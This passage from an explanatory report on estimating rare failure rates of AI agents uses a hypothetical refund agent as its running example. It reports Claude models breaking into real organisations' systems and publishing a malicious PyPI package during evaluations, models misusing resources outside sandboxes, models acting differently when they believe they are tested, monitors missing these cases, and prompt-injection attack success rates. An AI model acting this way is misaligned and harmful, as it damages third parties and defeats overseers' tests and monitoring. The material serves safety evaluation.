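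Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. They set such systems aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. Many AI agents are closer to the exception. The shop's engineers, for example, could run thousands of copies of the refund agent at once on stored e-mails.

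Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found after 20 years that their basic message still held. Faster, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether people could trust the test equipment and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because they thought the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the confidence somebody wants.

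To show that the refund agent leaks the customer database less than once in 100,000 e-mails, the shop would need 300,000 e-mails without a leak, or a month of traffic. Showing that it happens less than once in 100 million would take 82 years of traffic. Importance sampling, which tests dangerous situations more often than they normally occur, can sometimes reduce the number of runs. With direct testing, though, premise 4 holds for wrong refunds but fails for sufficiently rare disasters.

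### Runs that repeat each other

Test suites often contain few scenarios and many repetitions. Suppose the engineers write 100 customer complaints and run the agent 100 times on each. They have 10,000 runs, but if the agent handles a complaint correctly once, it will probably do so again. With n runs in total, m runs per scenario and a correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario, the test is worth about

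n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. If ρ is 0.3, this comes to 10,000 / 30.7, or about 326. So if no run fails, the engineers can claim a failure rate below roughly 0.9%, not 0.03%.

More repetitions hardly help. A million runs of each complaint would still provide only about as much information as 333 independent runs, while another 100 complaints would double that amount. Similarly, in its September 2026 study of the intrusions that Claude models committed during cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts and noted that more samples from the same points would add little precision.

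The engineers also can't estimate ρ from a clean test, because every run had the same result. They have to estimate it from a harder test in which some runs fail.

Correlation matters even more when a team relies on several checkers. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on the answer. If each version fails independently once in a million executions, the chance that the vote goes wrong within an hour is about one in 100 million. If the versions can fail together, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1986 experiment in which programs written by separate people failed on the same inputs substantially more often than expected.

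Language models that check other language models can also fail along with them. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the intrusions, the ones that read the model's reasoning missed the case Anthropic considered most worrying. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this.

### Failures that the grader misses

A clean run is one in which nobody noticed a failure. If the grader catches a share s of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs rises to about 3/(ns). With 1,000 clean runs and a grader that catches 70% of wrong refunds, the engineers can claim a wrong-refund rate below about 0.43%.

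False alarms raise the estimate. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 0.4%, and the grader catches 80% of the failures but also flags 1% of correct refunds. The grader will flag about 1.3% of all runs, more than three times the true rate. The engineers can correct for this if they know both of the grader's error rates, but when failures are rare, small errors in those rates can greatly distort the corrected estimate. If the grader really flags 1.2% of correct refunds and they assume 1%, their corrected estimate will be about 0.65% instead of 0.4%.

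To measure what share of failures a grader catches, engineers need failures that have already been identified. If the grader catches all 50 of a set, they can claim with 95% confidence that it catches at least 94% of failures of that kind. But an agent that rarely fails doesn't produce 50 examples, so people usually have to invent some, and invented failures may be easier to spot than real ones.

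Anthropic used language models to grade most of its experiments on the intrusions and couldn't check every verdict by hand. It advises more caution about absolute rates from a single grader than about comparisons between conditions. The advice makes sense because a grader that misses 30% of failures in both conditions doesn't change the ratio of the two measured rates. But the shop needs the absolute rate to calculate its losses.

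### Updates to the agent

A measured failure rate applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. In November 2026 Anthropic published a test called Siren, which gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful resources outside the permitted area. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused such resources in 25.8% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in 0.6% to 1.6%. Applying Mythos 5's rate to Mythos 5.2 would have overestimated its failures by a factor of at least 16. If an update made an agent worse, the old rate would underestimate its failures.

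Daniels and Tudor agree with Chambers that any change to software restarts the count, unless someone can justify keeping the old data. If the supplier replaces the refund agent's model every four months, each version handles about 1.2 million e-mails. Even if a version makes no mistakes, the shop cannot show a failure rate lower than one in 400,000 before it is replaced.

The shop could use the old record as a prior and give it partial weight. How much weight depends on how often updates have made things worse, and Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for a similar question. If a development method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, after ten harmless updates, the manager should still allow a one-in-twelve chance that the next one does harm.

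### Tests that don't resemble use

Suppose the agent issues wrong refunds on 3% of e-mails about January returns and on 0.1% of all others. If January returns make up 1% of the test e-mails but 10% of e-mails in the busy season, the test will show a failure rate of about 0.13%, while the true rate in that season is 0.39%.

If the engineers know the mix of e-mails, they can correct for it by measuring each kind separately. But a 1,000-run test with this mix contains only ten January returns, and the agent will probably get all ten right. The engineers would have to add several hundred more to measure the 3% failure rate with any precision.

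Daniels and Tudor give an example of a difference engineers might not think of. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without failing from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, and then fail the next day. The rule of three would have put its failure rate below one in 11,700 hours. They take this as evidence that software failure rates usually rest on the false assumption that every run has the same chance of success.

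The example is a good warning, but it doesn't show that estimation is hopeless, because four consecutive years without a leap day are not a random sample of dates. The engineers could set the clock in their tests to 10,000 random dates, and about seven of them would be 29 February. But someone would first have to suspect that dates matter.

Daniels and Tudor also say that software, unlike a machine part, does not wear out and is simply right or wrong. This objection is weaker for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random and can handle the same e-mail correctly one time and wrongly the next.

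### Models that recognize a test

Even a test with the right mix of e-mails can mislead if the agent behaves differently because it believes it is in a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of this problem with OpenAI. Training against "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, reduced their rate in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were in a test and more if they didn't. So part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

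This matters more the more often the model recognizes a test. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only about 100 of 1,000 clean runs count as evidence, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. The effect is presumably smaller for honest mistakes, because an agent that can't make sense of a complicated order history won't do better when it suspects a test.

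In Anthropic's 2026 intrusions, models made the opposite mistake and treated the real internet as part of a test. Their prompts had falsely told them that they had no internet access. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only about 1% of them to be real.

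The answers also changed with the supposed audience. When Anthropic paused the transcript and asked Mythos 5 about possible harm, the model acknowledged it 13% of the time. That rose to 27% when Anthropic promised that no operator would read the answer. Anthropic describes this effect as not large, but such differences make behaviour under observation a poor sample of behaviour in general.

Better simulations only partly solve this problem. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly writing that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world, where that statement would be false.

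### Many steps and many users

In Garman's argument for Greenlight, an error rate of 0.1% per step left an agent about a 37% chance of finishing a 1,000-step task without an error. To have a 99% chance, the agent needs an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step. Showing this takes 300,000 clean steps, or 300 clean tasks. Counting steps instead of tasks doesn't reduce the testing the engineers need, because 300 clean tasks are also enough to show, by the rule of three, that fewer than 1% of tasks go wrong.

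The per-step calculation may also mislead, because it assumes that every step is equally risky. An agent that notices and repairs nine errors in ten has a 90% chance of finishing the 1,000 steps without a lasting error. Other agents get worse as they go on. When Anthropic inserted a reminder to stay within the task's scope just before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time. When the reminder came three of the model's own turns earlier, it stopped only 40% of the time. In the original run, Mythos 5 published its first malicious package around action 1,400 of 1,881, so a test that ended after 1,000 actions would have missed that.

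Failures also add up over users. If the manager starts with no opinion and sees n clean test runs, the probability that the next m runs are also clean is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If the agent handles 1,000 test e-mails without a failure, it has about a 9% chance of handling all 10,000 e-mails on its first day without one. After 100,000 test e-mails without a failure, the chance is 91%.

A supplier that serves 1,000 such shops handles ten million e-mails a day. If the agent fails once in a million e-mails, the shops have ten failures a day in total, but each shop has one only about every 100 days. The supplier can measure rare failures far better than any single shop can, if the shops notice and report them.

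### Counting Anthropic's intrusions

The intrusions at Anthropic are a rare case where a company published both the number of serious failures and the number of runs it searched. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one per 47,000 runs. The incidents involved six runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs of one evaluation.

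In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found that its first search had missed a set of runs with internet access. In one of the missed incidents, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organizations' systems. This brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. The Clopper-Pearson intervals are wide whichever way one counts.

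| What counts as a failure | Failures | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents known in July | 3 | 1 in 47,000 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| Runs known in July | 6 | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 10,800 |
| Incidents known in September | 4 | 1 in 35,300 | 1 in 129,000 to 1 in 13,800 |
| Runs known in September | 7 | 1 in 20,100 | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 9,800 |

All four rows use the original 141,006 runs. The missed runs belong in the September rows too, so the true September rates are lower than the table shows.

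Counting incidents is probably better than counting runs for the interval, since the four attacks by Opus 4.7 all happened because the evaluation's fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. But even the four incidents weren't independent, because they all happened in evaluations by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Without that mistake, the count would probably have been zero.

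After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no further cases of similar severity. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts come from tasks in which nobody had asked Claude to break into anything. The count also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5, in which the model was deliberately given internet access.

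Before July 2026, the known count of runs with intrusions was zero. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact. The two victims it could reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions either. Someone who assumed from this that all 141,006 runs were clean would have used the rule of three to claim a rate below one in 47,000. By September, Anthropic knew of seven runs with intrusions. At the claimed rate, it should have expected at most three in 141,006 runs, and at most six even if the first search had missed as many runs as it covered.

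These rates don't show how Claude would behave in an office or a shop, because the models ran without the safeguards of the released products and their task was to break into a computer. The overall rate also combines how often a model gets into such a situation with what it does there. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of its attempts, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Those percentages are a better starting point than one in 47,000 for anyone who plans to use these models where such situations are common.

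## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

The shop would need 82 years of e-mail to show by plain sampling that its agent leaks the customer database less than once in 100 million e-mails. Since 2024, researchers have tried to estimate such small probabilities for language models with far fewer runs, mostly by adapting statistical methods developed for rare events in fields like finance and manufacturing. If these methods work, premise 4 covers much rarer failures than the rule of three suggests.

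### One prompt or many

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so each e-mail has its own probability of causing a failure. The failure rate over all the e-mails the shop receives is the average of these probabilities.

Suppose one agent always fails on one e-mail in a thousand and never on the rest, while another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on every e-mail. Both fail 0.1% of the time, and a test that runs each agent once per e-mail can't distinguish them. But if an engineer picks one e-mail at random and runs each agent on it 10,000 times, the first agent will almost certainly never fail, and the second will fail about ten times.

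Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of repeated test on five models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They used 313 harmful requests, none of which included a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). For each request, they compared 10,000 randomly sampled answers with the single answer produced by always picking the most probable word.

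| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge, a language model that scored the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 will report a harmful answer to about 63% of requests, even if the tested model never gives one. Still, the table shows how little a single answer reveals about a model that answers the same question for thousands of people.

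Small changes to a prompt can also change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate in real use.

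### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure by making it common and then correcting for the change. The engineers build an altered version of the model, called the *proposal*, that fails much more often. They sample n answers from the proposal and compute

estimate = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th answer, and h(xᵢ) is 1 if that answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The original model gives the answer with probability p(xᵢ), and the proposal gives it with probability q(xᵢ). A failure that the proposal makes 1,000 times more likely counts as a thousandth of a failure.

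Suppose the true failure rate is one in a million. Plain sampling has a relative error of about 1/√(np), where n is the number of runs and p is the failure rate, so an error of 10% requires 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures. Suppose instead that the engineers sample from a proposal distribution under which the agent fails 10% of the time and every kind of failure is exactly 100,000 times more likely. In 900 runs they see about 90 failures, and they count each one as 1/100,000 of a failure. The estimate is (90/900) × (1/100,000), or one in a million, and its relative error is also 10%.

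Real proposals never raise the probability of every failure by the same factor. Suppose the agent can leak the database in two ways. It attaches the file to an e-mail once in ten million runs and pastes the contents into a reply nine times in ten million. The engineers' proposal attaches the file in 10% of runs but pastes the contents only once in ten million. In 900 runs they see about 90 attachments, each counting as a millionth of a failure, and no pastes, so they estimate the failure rate at one in ten million, which is a tenth of the true rate.

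The team couldn't detect the problem from their data, because the 90 failures all have the same weight and so the estimate looks accurate to within 10%. The method is still *unbiased*, meaning that its estimates are right on average, but only because about one team in 11,000 would see a pasted leak. That single run would count as nine failures and raise the team's estimate to about 1%. The other teams would all report a rate far too low.

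*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem under-coverage. It notes that training a proposal to fail more often can cause under-coverage, because the training may concentrate on the few failures that are easiest to find.

Importance sampling also needs the probability of every answer under both models, and most ways of building a proposal need the model's weights. A shop that rents a commercial model usually has access to neither, so the supplier would have to make the estimate.

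### Tests against known answers

To check such estimates, researchers need failures whose true rate they already know. Wu and Hilton (2024), who started this line of work with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, got them by using tiny models with one, two or four layers. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so all the randomness came from the prompts. Wu and Hilton generated eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish words, and asked how often a particular token would come next.

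Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts for each model and kind of prompt to establish the tokens' true probabilities. They then gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs and tested it on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. On the four-layer model, the better of two importance samplers was typically off by a factor of roughly five, compared with about 14 for a method that gave the same answer for every token. Both figures understate the error, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

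Importance sampling can't give a useful estimate unless it finds at least one failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose outputs look random. Any chosen 256-bit output has an estimated probability of one in 2^256, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

They therefore also tried a method that doesn't search for failures. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, splits each record into two parts, and recombines parts from different prompts as if they were independent. About 65,000 records yield 4.3 billion combinations. The method did better than guessing but worse than importance sampling, and adding records didn't make up the difference because the parts weren't independent.

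Later researchers studied failures that arise from randomness in a model's answers to a fixed prompt. To sample harmful answers more often, Angell and colleagues built proposal distributions by shifting the model's activations towards such answers. Their estimates mostly agreed with those from plain sampling and needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But they could check only the requests for which 10,000 plain samples included at least one harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, they estimated a probability of five in a trillion, which is too low to verify by plain sampling.

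Yang and colleagues were able to test much rarer events because they chose ones whose probabilities they could establish independently. They changed the model's weights to make the event more likely and added a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Their method doesn't need examples of the failure to start with, unlike that of Angell and colleagues. They evaluated it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and a Gemma-2 model (about 2.6 billion).

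In the setting that was easiest to verify, whether certain tokens appeared in the output, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. This figure accounts for training the proposal. With GPT-2 and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, or a factor of about 16. If the true rate were one in 100 million, the engineers might therefore report anything from about one in 6 million to one in 1.6 billion.

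That is good enough to tell a one-in-a-million failure from a one-in-a-billion failure. But leaking a database is far more complicated than producing a particular token, and the engineers would have no true rate to compare their estimate with.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Engineers can also estimate a rare event as a series of more common ones. Suppose the agent leaks the database only if it opens the file without needing to, then copies it into a draft, and then sends the draft. If each stage follows from the previous one with probability 1/100, the probability of a leak is

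1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

With *splitting*, the engineers first run the agent until they have a few hundred cases in which it opened the file. They make many copies of those cases and continue each one with fresh randomness to see how often the agent copies the file into a draft. Then they do the same for the last stage. In the ideal case, where every copy has the same chance of reaching the next stage, they need about 30,000 runs per stage for a relative error of 10%, or 90,000 runs in total instead of 100 million.

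Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to half-written answers. They start with a fixed number of equally weighted answers and pause the model at regular intervals. At each pause, they use the model's internal activations to estimate how close each answer is to the failure, and group the answers by that estimate. They then copy some answers and drop others so that every group has about the same number, while keeping each group's total weight unchanged.

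For example, if 990 of 1,000 answers look harmless and 10 look dangerous, the next round might have 500 of each. The harmless-looking answers then share a total weight of 0.99, and the dangerous-looking ones share 0.01. The estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers at the end.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however badly the groups are chosen. Their method needs no proposal, because the original model writes every word, and it can reuse the same answers if the definition of harm changes. They report better estimates than plain sampling on safety tasks with both small and large models. But an unbiased estimate can still be misleading, as in the example of the two kinds of database leak. If the agent usually leaks the file by a route that looks harmless until the last moment, the method will drop most of the answers that leak it.

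Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, use splitting on the activations of the same tiny models that Wu and Hilton studied. Their more general point is that the best method depends on how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. Wu and Hilton had scored each estimate with the penalty

r − ln r − 1

where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate that is ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, while one that is ten times too high gets only 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. This is why Wu and Hilton had to adjust their estimates, using true probabilities that nobody would have in practice.

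Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user set how heavily underestimates are penalized. When they penalized errors in both directions about equally, their splitting method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

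### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Knowing the exact probability of failure on each test prompt doesn't tell a company how likely failure is on prompts nobody tested. A company might test 1,000 prompts and then receive a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts the highest failure probabilities among the untested prompts from the highest among the tested ones.

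They estimate each test prompt's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour and keep the ten highest. They then assume that

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where Q(n) is roughly the highest probability to expect among n prompts, and the ten prompts determine the constants c and k. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about maxima, gives some reason to expect this pattern.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a 10^−6 probability of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the worst of 10,000 has a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

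Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments they measured the model's probability of producing one specific sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling any answers.

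The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of only the worst ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

The average error was larger than these percentages suggest, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of about 3,000 or more. A developer who relies on a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of that 28%.

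In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. It also assumes that the worst prompts the company hasn't seen resemble the worst ones it has seen. The program that fails only on 29 February would violate this assumption, because testing it on other dates would reveal no sign of the problem.

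Angell and colleagues combined a similar forecast with their importance-sampling estimates. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and did so quite accurately. However, the test was easy because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request probably had rewordings in both groups.

### Searching instead of sampling

Lin and colleagues think evaluators should search for unsafe behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear in a sample. Their framework, BOA, explores a tree of things an agent could do. It extends the agent's output a few tokens at a time, carries out the tool calls, and continues from the results. It tries many different branches at first, then concentrates on those that look dangerous.

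Nobody can search the whole tree, so the evaluator chooses a fraction ε and ignores any trajectory less than ε times as likely as a typical one of the same length. The *safety score* is

probability of the safe trajectories above this limit / probability of all trajectories above it

A score of 1 means that every trajectory above the limit is safe, but the agent could still fail on the others. If the trajectories above the limit make up 40% of the total probability, the score doesn't cover the other 60%, which could include many failures that are each unlikely.

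Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from a benchmark for agent safety, with a limit of ten minutes per prompt. The best average scores were 0.53 for Qwen2.5 32B and 0.52 for Llama-3.1 70B. On some prompts, all four models behaved safely when they always picked the most probable word. Llama-3.1 70B scored only 0.88 on those prompts.

Lin and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that cause trouble, so these scores aren't failure rates for a real agent. They describe the score as the share of explored trajectories that the judge labelled safe. Because the search is biased toward dangerous branches, that share matches the agent's probability of behaving safely only if each branch is weighted by how likely it is.

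BOA seems more useful for finding failures and comparing agents. It gives engineers the exact steps that led to each failure it finds. When Lin and colleagues added a general safety reminder to Llama-3.1 8B's prompt, the model's average score on seven prompt-injection tests fell from 0.40 to 0.33. Specific instructions not to trust outside text raised it to 0.83. BOA took two to six minutes per prompt on average, so a developer could easily repeat such a comparison after every update.

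### A proof that a model is at least this unsafe

A search can also lead to a proof. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Alessandro Abate, a co-author, leads the ARIA-funded project on certifying agents.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If an answer consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.001, the model gives that answer once in every 100,000 attempts on average.

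Suppose a search finds three different harmful answers, which the model gives with probabilities of four, two and one in a million. Each run produces only one answer, so the probabilities add up, and the model gives a harmful answer with a probability of at least seven in a million. This bound is proven, so it has no confidence level. Finding more harmful answers can only raise it.

Nazeri and colleagues also assume that once an answer becomes harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. When the search reaches a harmful partial answer, they can therefore count the probability of every continuation without exploring any. To decide where to search, they compare the model's activations with those for known harmful answers. If this comparison is misleading, the only effect is that the search finds fewer harmful answers, which makes the bound lower than it could have been.

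For the upper bound, they sample answers and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval, which can miss the true value in at most a stated share of cases. The table shows some of their results for two models, each with a different prompt and 1,000 generated tokens per method. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words.

| Model | Temperature | Proved lower bound | Statistical upper bound |
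|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.2 | 4 × 10^−19 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.6 | 8 × 10^−8 | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0 | 4 × 10^−7 | 5.2% |
| Phi-4 | 0.2 | 0 | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 0.6 | 8 × 10^−23 | 26% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 2 × 10^−14 | 26% |

Plain sampling produced no harmful answers in any of these cases, so its lower bound was always zero. The upper bounds are high because 1,000 tokens are enough for only a few answers. For instance, a bound of 26% corresponds to about 12 answers without a failure.

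For Phi-4 at temperature 1.0, the true probability of failure could be anywhere from two in 100 trillion to about one in four. That lower bound is too small to justify rejecting a model. It would be useful only if the search found failures that are reasonably likely, as it might with a larger budget or a worse model.

The proof also covers only what the judge counts as harmful. In these experiments, the judge counted any answer containing one of three chemical names as harmful, even if the answer named the chemical only to warn against it. The bound applies to a single prompt, so even a perfect bound wouldn't give the failure rate over a month of e-mail.

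### Why the upper bound is harder

Engineers can prove a lower bound on how unsafe a model is by finding some of its harmful answers, but to prove an upper bound they have to rule out harm in nearly everything else it could write.

In principle, the engineers could use the same tree to limit how likely a harmful answer could be. If they added up the probabilities of harmless answers and reached 99.9999%, the probability of a harmful answer could be at most one in a million. But the harmless answers are spread over far too many branches to check. If an answer has 100 tokens and each has a probability of one half, the answer's probability is about one in 10^30, so the engineers would have to check around 10^30 such answers.

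The difficulty disappears when the model has very few possible outputs. Suppose the refund agent's model can answer only "approve" or "refuse". For a given e-mail, the engineers can read the probabilities of both answers directly from the model, without sampling. If the correct answer is "refuse" and the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.00002, it will fail on that e-mail an average of twice in 100,000 runs. But the engineers would still have to use a sample to estimate the failure rate across next month's e-mails.

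## Failure rates when an attacker chooses the inputs

The estimates so far rely on the fact that most customers write to the shop because a parcel is late, and hardly any are looking for a sentence that makes the agent fail. A fraudster looks for such a sentence, and once he finds one he can send it as often as he likes. According to premise 5, trials can still yield useful failure rates against such an attacker, with qualifications.

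### The average and the worst case

Suppose an odd wording always makes the agent refund a stranger, and one e-mail in a billion contains it by chance. At 10,000 e-mails a day, the shop would receive it about once in 274 years. If the engineers test the agent on three million randomly chosen e-mails, they have a 99.7% chance of missing it, and they can correctly claim a failure rate below one in a million. But a fraudster who discovers the wording and sends it 50 times a day gets 50 refunds a day.

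The engineers measured the agent's average failure rate over the usage distribution, but the fraudster's success depends on the highest probability of failure among all the e-mails he can find. Random tests give a good estimate of the average even if nobody understands how the agent works. They provide very little information about the maximum, because an agent can pass any given set of tests and still fail on an e-mail outside it.

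The engineers need to know something about the system's structure to learn about the maximum. If a single line of code compares the refund with 100 dollars, one test at 100.00 dollars and another at 100.01 show how the code will treat nearly every other amount. Randomized smoothing also gives a worst-case result, because a theorem limits how quickly the probability of a label can fall as the image changes. Nobody has proved a useful limit of this kind for e-mails to a language model. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording can make a harmful answer far more likely.

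The fraudster can find a worse e-mail if he is more skilled, searches for longer or sees more of the agent's responses. Testers therefore have to imitate his search, which is much harder than collecting a fair sample of e-mails.

### Per attempt, per task and within k attempts

Suppose the shop hires a tester to attack the agent. She picks ten forbidden results, such as a refund to a stranger's card, and makes ten attempts at each. She gets the refund on her first attempt and on seven later ones. She gets another customer's address on her sixth and ninth attempts, and never gets the other eight results.

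Her success rate *per attempt* is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Her rate *per task* is 2 out of 10, or 20%. The rate *within k attempts* is the share of tasks on which at least one of the first k attempts succeeds. Here it is 10% for k = 5 and 20% for k = 10. A rate per task means little unless the tester also states the number of attempts, because more attempts can raise the rate but never lower it.

A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% success rate in Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker, and calls it a meaningful risk. If every attempt has an independent 1% chance, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

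1 − 0.99^k

This comes to about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

Real attempts aren't independent, as the earlier figures for GPT-5.6 Sol suggested. The average success rate would also be 1% if attempts always succeeded on one task in 100 and always failed on the other 99, and then 100 attempts at each task would still succeed on only 1% of the tasks. If an attacker's attempts stay the same quality and succeed 1% of the time on average, the success rate within 100 attempts can be anywhere from 1% to 63%. If the attacker learns from failures, it can be higher than 63%.

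According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. One simple explanation that closely fits all three figures is that attacks never succeed on 37% of the tasks, and each attempt on the others has a 7.5% chance of success. This would give rates of 4.7%, 34% and 63%.

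### What the red-teaming competitions measured

The benchmark behind those figures comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The company also runs public competitions in *red teaming*, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does.

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan held a competition to attack AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Almost 2,000 people competed for prizes worth $171,800, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). They attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, in 44 simulated settings such as a medical office with patients' records. They didn't know which model they were attacking, but they saw its responses immediately and could adapt their attacks. Automated judges scored the results, and human experts decided appeals.

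Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. The success rate per user session was 12.7%. Participants eventually got every model to produce every type of forbidden behaviour they were asked to elicit. The failure rate for the same competition could therefore be reported as 3.4%, 12.7% or 100%, depending on whether it is counted by attempt, by session or by type of behaviour for each model.

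Attacks hidden in material the agent reads succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks the user typed directly. The refund agent is exposed to hidden attacks because its job is to read e-mails from strangers.

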